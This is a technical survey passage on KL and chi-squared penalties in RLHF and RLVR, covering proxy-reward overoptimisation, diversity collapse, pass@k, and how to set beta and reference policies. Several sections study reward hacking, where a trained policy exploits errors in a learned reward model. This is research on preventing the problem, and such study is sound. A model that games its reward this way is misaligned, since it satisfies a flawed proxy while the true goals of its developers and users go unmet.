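$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\Big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] - 1$$

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself. For the policy that produces the 1,000-point response 1% of the time, the KL is 0.08 but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

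Chi-squared also has a direct link to reward-model error. Let $e(y)$ be the error on response $y$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

so it limits how much worse the reward model can be on the policy's responses than on the reference's. In the same example, the root-mean-square error under the reference is 1 point. The bound allows an average error of 10.05 under the policy, and the actual value is 10.

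Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a training method, χPO, on this result. Its objective subtracts $\beta\big(\tfrac12 \chi^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big)$ from the expected reward. With $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ that makes the probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$z + \log z = \frac{r - \lambda}{\beta}$$

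The KL penalty alone gives only the $\log z$ term, so the ratios grow exponentially with the reward. The extra $z$ term makes large ratios grow linearly. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no ratio exceeds roughly $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for KL. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-million response scores 2 points above the rest, the Boltzmann-optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ produces that response 99.8% of the time. With the mixed penalty and the same $\beta$, the optimal policy produces it about once in 55,000 responses.

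A pure chi-squared penalty gives $z = \max\big(0, (r-\lambda)/\beta\big)$, which can give low-reward responses zero probability. A method like DPO could not recover the rewards of those responses from the policy, so Huang and colleagues keep the KL term.

The same $\beta$ can constrain the policy more strongly under one penalty than another, so a fairer comparison uses the best $\beta$ for each penalty. The table does this for the four-response example in which the reward model gives the last response a 4 although its true reward is 0.

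| Penalty | Best $\beta$ | KL from reference (nats) | Probability of overrated response | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | 1.9 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.63 | 0.74 |
| $\beta(\tfrac12\chi^2 + \mathrm{KL})$ | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |
| $\tfrac12\beta\chi^2$ | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 1.13 |

Linear reweighting moves probability away from the worst response without giving as much of it to the highest-scoring one. When the scores are right, this results in a lower reward. At 0.84 nats, the Boltzmann-optimal policy has a proxy reward of 2.47, against 2.13 for chi-squared alone at almost the same KL.

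### The evidence for χPO

χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the log-ratio in the loss with the ratio plus the log-ratio, and also clips the difference between the two responses. Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ preference pairs from the reference, the policy falls short of any comparison policy by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is one plus the chi-squared divergence of that comparison policy. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the least well covered policy that the network could represent.

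The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a network that can represent the optimum. The bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 3,000 for $R = 4$. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that cannot be determined from the data.

In their experiment, 1-billion-parameter models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
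|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With DPO's standard settings (the first row), the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when the penalty is weak or training runs too long. It therefore reduces the harm from a bad setting but hardly improves the best result. χPO also stayed closer to the reference at the same $\beta$, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall.

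### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues reach chi-squared from a different starting point. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $\omega$ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and they define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true reward is lower than the reference's. They prove that

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\omega}\Big(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\omega^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

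where the standard deviations are those under the reference. If training makes the right-hand side positive, the true reward must have risen. The required penalty is weaker when the correlation is higher.

In the overrated-response example, $\omega$ is 0.56. For the best chi-squared policy in the table, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.29, and the actual gain is 0.53. For the Boltzmann-optimal policy with $\beta = 1$, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.015, and the actual loss is 0.012. The guarantee is not always useful, because Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

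For multi-step tasks, the divergence in this bound compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, which is the same distribution that REPS constrains. For a chatbot that gives one response, this means comparing response probabilities. For other agents, the visit frequencies cannot be computed directly, so training requires a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

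The experiments support the multi-step argument more strongly than the switch from KL to chi-squared. In the glucose simulation, where higher is better, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands). Training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the reference, while penalising visited states and actions together gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. In the RLHF test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward, and the reference scored 16.37. The median was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Without any penalty the median was 9.16, so here the KL penalty prevented most of the damage.

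### Limits of chi-squared and later work

Chi-squared is difficult to use for long responses because it is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$. The PPO policy in the earlier comparison with REBEL was 27 nats from its reference, so its chi-squared divergence was at least $5 \times 10^{11}$. The bound on reward-model error would then be more than 700,000 times the error under the reference. The guarantee is useful only when the policy is within a few nats of the reference, where the KL penalty is also less likely to fail. Sample estimates of chi-squared are also noisy, because a few responses with enormous probability ratios dominate the average.

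Later theory extends these ideas. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which at order 2 equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. Any fixed limit on this divergence bounds the proxy gain for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-t^a}$ for some $a > 0$, including some heavy-tailed rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a robust-optimisation method on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) treats KL and chi-squared as members of one family and notes that the field still lacks a unified analysis of that family.

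Another approach is to make the reward model itself more cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar responses. PPO needed no KL penalty with this reward model, but did much better with one when trained on the ordinary proxy. Like the cautious ensembles described earlier, this approach addresses the error in the reward directly, but it works only to the extent that the reward model is pessimistic about the responses that training finds. None of these alternatives has become standard, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

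## How the penalised objective loses diversity

RLHF and RLVR runs often end in diversity collapse, where the policy gives only a few of the good responses that the reference could produce. This happens even though the KL penalty contains an entropy term, which should keep the policy varied. The collapse matters when people sample a model many times, for instance to search for a proof or a molecule, or to get several drafts of a story. Part of the loss is present in the Boltzmann-optimal policy itself, so even a perfect optimiser would reproduce it. The rest arises because trained networks do not reach that policy.

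### Diversity in the optimal policy

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the earlier formula for the ratio between two responses' optimal probabilities. This ratio equals the ratio of their reference probabilities times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards.

If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is the same as under the reference policy, for every $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ makes low-reward responses less likely, but it doesn't make the rarer of two equally rewarded responses more likely relative to the other.

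When $\beta$ is small, a small reward gap between two responses has a large effect on the ratio of their probabilities. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ at $\beta = 0.05$ and by about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.001$. With a learned reward model, a gap of 0.1 can easily be noise, but at $\beta = 0.001$ it determines which response the policy still produces.

When the better response is less likely under the reference policy, the effects of reward and reference probability cancel at one value of $\beta$. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, two good responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. They are equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$. Their probabilities stay within a factor of three of each other only for $\beta$ between about 0.08 and 0.31. Below that range the response with the higher reward dominates,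 and above it the response with the higher reference probability does.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that correctly solving the problem produces collapse. This follows directly from the formula when rewards are graded and $\beta$ is small. When correct answers have equal rewards, the formula supports this conclusion less strongly, because the optimum keeps the reference policy's imbalance between those answers but does not add to it.

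*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, stating that a KL-regularised model "cannot collapse" because the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability. But a positive probability does not guarantee diversity, since a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

### When the network cannot represent the optimum

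With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on correctness as $\beta$ falls. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. If the reference is right 35% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ is within 0.0001 of the filtered model in total variation. The filtered model preserves the variety of the reference's correct answers, so in theory a small $\beta$ does not reduce diversity among them.

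A network may be unable to represent this target. To sample from the filtered model token by token, the network must compute how likely each next token is to lead to a correct answer. Always giving one memorised answer is much easier, because the network only has to make one token likely at each position. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that, for some language models and simple checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered model.

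Suppose a policy can choose between two methods of solving a problem but cannot make either more reliable. One is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, and the reference uses them equally often. The filtered model would use them in the ratio 53 to 47. The restricted policy cannot discard a method's wrong answers, so each method acts like a single response with a reward of 0.9 or 0.8. This creates a reward gap between the methods even though the checker scores all correct answers equally. At $\beta = 0.05$ the best such policy uses the more reliable method 88% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.001$ it almost never uses the other.

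Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a group of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together under gradient updates, and find that these groups largely match recognisable solution methods. For any fixed penalty based on KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, nearly all the probability goes to one strategy when the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$. With a KL penalty and four strategies that are equally common in the reference, the best one gets 99% of the probability if its reward is $5.7\beta$ higher than the others'. At $\beta = 0.001$, a difference of 0.6 percentage points in success rate is enough.

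Dymetman reaches the same conclusion by comparing arbitrary policies. The difference in objective between two policies is the difference in their success rates minus $\beta$ times the difference in their KL from the reference. When $\beta$ is small, the policy with the higher success rate has the higher objective. In one example with three correct responses, a policy close to the filtered model is right 93% of the time. A second policy puts 88% of its probability on a single response and is right 98% of the time. The second policy has the higher objective when $\beta$ is below about 0.064.

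### An experiment with 27 sequences

Dymetman demonstrated the problem in a case small enough to compute exactly. A response consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and it is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible responses are correct. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so it cannot condition the last token on the first.

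At $\beta = 0.02$, averaged over eight random base models, the trained policy was correct with probability 0.996. Its total variation distance from the filtered model was 0.70, although a direct search found bigram policies at a distance of about 0.36. Dymetman also fitted a bigram policy by minimising the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{filtered} \,\|\, \pi)$, which was 0.95 nats for the fitted policy and 5.86 for the trained one.

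The forward-KL fit is not a good policy either. It was right only 43% of the time, compared with 25% to 42% for the base models, so the fit kept its variety by continuing to give wrong answers. A bigram model cannot be both accurate and close to the filtered model.

In the main run, the policy at $\beta = 0.2$ put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token. At $\beta = 0.01$ it put 99.6% on just one of them. The bigram restriction explains why six of the nine correct sequences disappeared, since a bigram policy that is always correct can produce at most three different sequences. It does not explain why two more disappeared, because a bigram policy can produce all three repeated sequences in their reference proportions. That policy is always correct and has a lower KL from the reference than one that produces a single sequence, so its objective is higher at every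 $\beta$. Gradient ascent therefore did not find the best bigram policy.

Dymetman saw the same failure with a policy class that includes the filtered model. The policy still collapsed when trained from the base model at a small $\beta$, but it collapsed much less when training started from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$. This suggests lowering $\beta$ gradually.

### Gradient steps favour the more common answer

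Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for this extra loss. They consider a softmax policy over a list of outcomes and follow the gradient of the expected reward. If $p_i$ is an outcome's probability and $a_i$ its advantage, then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Two correct outcomes have the same advantage, but the more common one is sampled more often and so receives a larger total update.

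Suppose a policy gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05 and is otherwise wrong. By the time 99% of its responses are correct, the ratio of the two probabilities has grown from 3 to about 39. REPS's exact exponential updates would have kept it at 3.

Sinha and colleagues prove collapse for an objective with no KL term, though they describe it as inevitable even with a KL penalty. With the penalty, the exact gradient is zero only at the optimal policy, where the ratio is 3 again. But the penalty's gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.001$ a run may end long before the ratio recovers. The penalty does not cause this drift, since *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies diversity collapse with $\beta = 0$ throughout.

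A test by GX-Chen and colleagues fits this explanation better than their own. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with either "1" or "2" and gave both answers a reward of 1. With an ordinary KL penalty and $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on "1", which the base model favoured. The optimal policy would have kept the base model's ratio between the two answers, so these runs lost more diversity than the objective requires.

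### Evidence from repeated attempts

Researchers usually measure the loss of diversity by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26%, and its average pass@256 is above 99%. If training changes the two success rates to 95% and 0.05%, average pass@1 rises to 48% but average pass@256 falls to 56%.

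Many studies have found this pattern in RLVR, with pass@k for large $k$ sometimes falling below the base model's. With a 0/1 reward, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every prompt, so it raises pass@k for every $k$. Any fall below the base model must therefore come from the network, training, or poor transfer to new problems.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures the effect on the training questions, so poor transfer cannot be the only explanation. It treats a training run as a series of attempts at each question and compares them with the same number of attempts by the base model. With both a Llama and a Qwen model, the policy eventually solved fewer questions during training than the base model did. Its answers also became less varied on questions it had not yet solved. Concentrating on known answers to some questions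 had evidently narrowed the policy's attempts at others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests which updates reduce diversity. Once a model solves a problem occasionally, further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@k for large $k$ but still sharpens the policy. When the researchers updated only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Updating on problems with higher success rates caused progressively larger declines. In standard runs, the later stages of training added little to pass@1 but accounted for much of the decline in pass@k. The paper also notes that an average decline can hide gains on some problems.

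Pass@k does not measure every kind of diversity. A policy that always gives the same correct solution has a perfect pass@k, even if the reference policy could produce ten others.

### Changing the divergence

One proposal replaces reverse KL with forward KL, which penalises a policy for dropping responses that the reference gives. This can mean using forward KL either as the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference or as the measure of distance from the policy to the filtered model.

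Using forward KL as the penalty changes the optimum to the form derived earlier for $k_3$ as a loss. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this optimum also keeps equally rewarded responses at their reference ratio. When rewards differ, it is not always more diverse than the Boltzmann-optimal policy, and in the four-response example it favoured the best response more strongly.

The experimental results conflict. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that forward KL and similar divergences improve both pass@1 and pass@k, and compares the forward-KL version to experience replay, in which a model keeps training on old data. But Yao and colleagues found that reverse KL worked better for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful. Huang, Xu and Li saw accuracy collapse late in training with both KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties.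 The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that reverse KL may better preserve a model's other abilities, because it can move one part of the distribution without changing the rest.

Using the filtered model as the target has a clearer justification. The reverse KL to it is infinite for any policy that sometimes gives a wrong answer, but the forward KL is finite. Minimising the forward KL means supervised fine-tuning on correct responses drawn from the reference. This needs many samples when correct answers are rare, and the bigram experiment shows that a restricted model can still have low accuracy. Dymetman reports that Kruszewski and colleagues tried a family of divergences between the two directions. The divergences closer to forward KL gave more diversity but somewhat lower accuracy.

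### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the reward so that the optimum itself is diverse. Their method, MARA, selects the responses in a batch that score above a threshold and takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor $z$. Each selected response $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

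The bonus exactly offsets the difference in reference probability, so the optimal policy makes all the selected responses equally likely. A correct response that is a third as likely as the anchor needs a bonus of only 0.11 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Substituting this reward into the objective removes the reference policy from the KL penalty on good responses and leaves a plain entropy bonus. This is reasonable when the threshold accounts for everything that matters in a response. If the reward checks only the final answer, MARA gives a garbled but correct solution as much weight as a clear one.

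In the task with two valid answers, many MARA runs gave "1" and "2" almost equally often. The results for open-ended chat were less clear. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.96 distinct kinds of answer with GRPO and 4.14 with MARA under a reverse-KL penalty, a difference smaller than the standard error. MARA averaged 4.62 with forward KL. Another diversity measure, based on meaning, showed no improvement over GRPO.

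Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. This cancels the advantage of common outcomes. Without a KL penalty, the policy then converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. For the four-response example these are 0, 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57, whatever the reference policy. Adding a constant to all the rewards changes these probabilities, though it would not change the Boltzmann-optimal policy. The method therefore suits a checker better than a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary.

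The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a GRPO group and sets a floor on that estimate so that rare outcomes do not receive very large rewards. Sinha and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on puzzles with many valid answers and measured what share of the valid answers it could produce.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
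| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions that fit the observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on the group size. With groups of four, the method recovered only 17.6% on the causal graphs, hardly more than plain GRPO. The method also needs a definition of when two responses have the same outcome. If the outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem, all correct solutions share it, and the method does nothing to preserve different lines of reasoning.

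Sinha et al. and GX-Chen et al. also tested their methods on drug design, but their results are hard to compare. On one task, the baseline found 100 high-scoring molecules after 1,427 evaluations in GX-Chen et al.'s runs, while the baseline of the same name in Sinha et al.'s had not found 100 after 5,000.

Huang, Xu and Li preserve different lines of reasoning more directly. Before training, another language model suggests several methods for each problem. The policy then makes a separate group of attempts with each suggestion, and an extra loss term keeps any one method from getting far ahead of the others. They report accuracy gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines. Their approach differs from the baselines in its prompts as well as its loss, so the extra term may account for only part of the gain.

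### Optimising pass@k directly

A run can also maximise pass@k itself, minus the usual KL penalty. Matrenok and colleagues derive the exact optimum for 0/1 rewards. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the derivative of $1-(1-p)^k$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, so raising $p$ is worth less on problems that the policy already solves. The optimum is again a Boltzmann-optimal policy, but with a coefficient that depends on the prompt:

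$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}}$$

Here $p^*$ is the success rate of the optimal policy. It depends on $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ in turn, so the two must agree. With $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the reference's success rate, the condition is

$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta \log \frac{p^*\,(1-p_{\mathrm{ref}})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(1-p^*)}$$

The left side falls and the right side grows as $p^*$ rises, so the equation has exactly one solution, which a program can find numerically. The table shows solutions for $\beta = 0.1$.

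| Reference success rate | Optimal success rate, $k = 1$ | Optimal success rate, $k = 4$ | $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ for $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.999 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 0.00001 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Matrenok and colleagues describe this as moving optimisation pressure from easy problems to hard ones. At the same $\beta$, however, the pressure decreases on almost all problems. With $k = 4$, it increases only where the optimal success rate is below 37%, which for $\beta = 0.1$ means problems that the reference policy solves less than once in about 37,000 attempts. For the first two problems in the table, the ordinary optimum even has the higher pass@4.

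The benefit must therefore come mainly from the network's imperfect fit to the optimal policy. A network that stops sharpening its answers to easy problems harms its attempts at harder ones less, which is consistent with the experiments on overtraining. Under the new objective, correct answers to the same problem also keep the same probability ratio as under the reference policy.

Only $\beta$ changes, so an existing algorithm can reach this optimum without drawing $k$ responses per prompt during training. KAPPO, a method from Matrenok and colleagues, estimates each prompt's $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ once from a stored set of reference responses, solves for $p^*$, and then either adjusts $\beta$ or rescales the reward. Its estimates are least reliable on the hardest problems, where the stored responses may include no successes.

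A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were trained on the MATH dataset and tested on the 2026 AIME. Training with $k = 1$ usually gave the best results for a few attempts, but its lead over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training with $k = 2$ or $4$ usually gave up some single-attempt accuracy but did better when the model had many attempts. In validation tests, a version that drew one new response per prompt performed about as well as a specialised pass@k algorithm that drew $k$ responses per prompt.

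## Choosing the penalty strength and the reference policy

Anyone setting up a run must decide whether to use a KL penalty, how strong to make it, and which policy to use as the reference. These choices depend mostly on how far the reward can be trusted and how long the run will last.

### Setting β for a learned reward

The optimal policy depends on $r$ and $\beta$ only through $r/\beta$, so $\beta$ has to suit the scale of the rewards. A checker that returns 1 and −1 needs twice the $\beta$ of one that returns 1 and 0 to give the same optimal policy.

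Rescaling a reward model's scores to variance 1 under the reference policy, as Ziegler and colleagues did, makes values of $\beta$ comparable between reward models. If the scores are also roughly normal, the optimal policy has a KL of $K$ nats from the reference when $\beta = 1/\sqrt{2K}$, which is 0.22 for 10 nats and 0.71 for 1 nat. These are only starting values, since real scores are not exactly normal and training may stop before it reaches the optimum.

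Choosing a target KL is harder. The number of comparisons used to train the reward model limits how high the KL can go before the model's scores become unreliable, but no formula gives the exact limit. One practical method is to train once with a weak penalty, save checkpoints, and have an independent judge compare their responses. The KL at which judged quality peaks is a reasonable target for later runs.

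Raising $\beta$ has a drawback even when the reward model is poor. In a sweep with a 1-billion-parameter model, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a larger $\beta$ kept the policy at a lower KL but also reduced exploration. The penalty controls how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the reward model is reliable in that direction.

### Holding the KL at a target

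Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target KL and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

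If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 11, the error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 adjustments.

The KL begins at zero, so the controller keeps lowering $\beta$ until the policy reaches the target. If that takes 100 adjustments, $\beta$ can fall to 13% of its initial value. The controller then raises $\beta$ slowly, so the policy may go well past the target before the penalty recovers. A sensible initial $\beta$ makes this less likely, and logging $\beta$ during training helps to catch it.

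Lambert reports that most recipes have since returned to a small fixed $\beta$ or none. The TRL training library has deleted its adaptive controller, and the open-instruct library uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05. A controller is still useful for comparing reward models or algorithms at equal KL.

### Success rates under 0/1 rewards

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, $\beta$ has a direct interpretation, because the optimal policy raises the log-odds of a correct answer by $1/\beta$:

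$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $p^*$ are the success rates of the reference policy and the optimal policy. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% raises the log-odds from −2.20 to 2.20, which requires $1/\beta = 4.39$, or $\beta \approx 0.23$. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate $p^*$ first, estimating $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from a batch of reference samples, and calculating $\beta$ from the two.

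| Reference success rate | $\beta$ for 90% | KL at 90% (nats) | $\beta$ for 99% | KL at 99% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 | 0.11 | 4.50 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 0.15 | 2.22 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

A real dataset mixes easy and hard problems, and the same $\beta$ gives them different optimal success rates. At $\beta = 0.23$, the optimal success rate is 45% for a problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time and 99% for one that it solves half the time.

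DeepSeek-R1 used $\beta = 0.001$, which raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1,000 and so multiplies the odds by about $10^{434}$. The optimal policy is essentially always right on any problem that the reference can solve at all. With such a small $\beta$, the trained policy's success rate depends on the network, the data and the length of the run rather than on $\beta$.

The penalty can still discourage drift that does not increase reward. Suppose a change in style adds 0.01 nats per token to the policy's KL divergence from the reference, over responses of 10,000 tokens. The total is 100 nats, and at $\beta = 0.001$ this lowers the objective as much as a fall of 10 percentage points in the success rate. GRPO's division by response length does not change this comparison, because it applies to both the reward term and the penalty.

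### What reward normalisation does to β

Standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for 0/1 rewards in a large group, weakens the penalty. The reward's pull and the penalty then balance at a success rate $p$ where

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

For a reference success rate of 10%, this equation has no solution if $\beta$ is below about 0.70. The right side is then larger than the left at every success rate, so training pushes the policy towards 100%. A coefficient of 0.23, chosen to give a 90% success rate, would therefore not hold the policy at 90%. With finite groups, the push weakens as the success rate approaches 100%, because the advantages are all zero in a group with only correct answers.

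The formula for $p^*$ applies directly if the program subtracts the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Extra reward terms and the scale of the reward also change the effect of $\beta$. If correctness earns 2 points instead of 1, a $\beta$ of 0.05 has the same effect as 0.025 on a 0/1 reward.

### Fixed, reset and moving references

A fixed reference is the natural choice when the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the data the reward model was trained on. In long runs, however, the penalty can eventually hinder useful changes.

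ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reasoning runs, resets the reference to the current policy when the reward stagnates. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) say these resets are meant to stop the KL term from overwhelming the reward. These researchers instead reset the reference on a fixed schedule, usually every 200 steps.

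A gentler alternative is to let the reference follow a moving average of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-m)\,\theta$$

Zhang and Ba got their best results with $m = 0.99$ and an update every 10 training steps. To see how fast such a reference moves, suppose that averaging weights also averages log-probabilities and that the policy always reaches the current optimum. After $n$ updates of the reference, the policy is then the optimum for a fixed-reference coefficient of

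$$\frac{\beta}{1 + (1-m)\,n}$$

With $m = 0$, each update is a full reset and the coefficient is $\beta/(n+1)$. With $m = 0.99$, 100 updates, or 1,000 training steps, weaken the penalty as much as one reset.

In Zhang and Ba's tests of a model that answers questions with a search engine, the moving average alone raised GRPO's mean accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. They also show that, for training to be stable, the learning rate multiplied by $\beta$ must stay below a limit. A strong penalty combined with a high learning rate can make the policy overshoot its reference in larger and larger swings.

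### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

In theory, training for $k$ stages at $\beta$ and resetting the reference between stages gives the same policy as one stage at $\beta/k$. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they compared resets at $\beta = 0.3$ with a fixed reference at $\beta = 0.06$, which should give the same policy after five stages. After 1,200 steps, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a clearly higher true reward.

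Other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better. A schedule that kept the original reference policy but lowered $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$ narrowed the gap. The table shows how often the larger reward model scored each policy's summary higher than the reference summary.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
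| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

The formal equality assumes that every stage reaches its optimum, but gradient training may not reach it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the reference gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. For every value of $\beta$, gradient ascent with a fixed reference either never achieves a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best or needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This happens because the best response first becomes extremely rare, even as the average reward rises.

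A small example shows how this begins. The best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, and a good response has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6. The remaining 0.2 is spread thinly over many responses with zero reward. The average reward is 0.74, so the advantages of the first two are 0.26 and 0.16. In the softmax policy used earlier to explain diversity collapse, each response's update is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.052 for the best response and 0.096 for the good one. After normalisation, the log-probability of the good response rises at a rate of 0.028, while that of the best response falls at a rate of 0.016. An exact exponential update would have raised both log-probabilities, with a larger increase for the best response.

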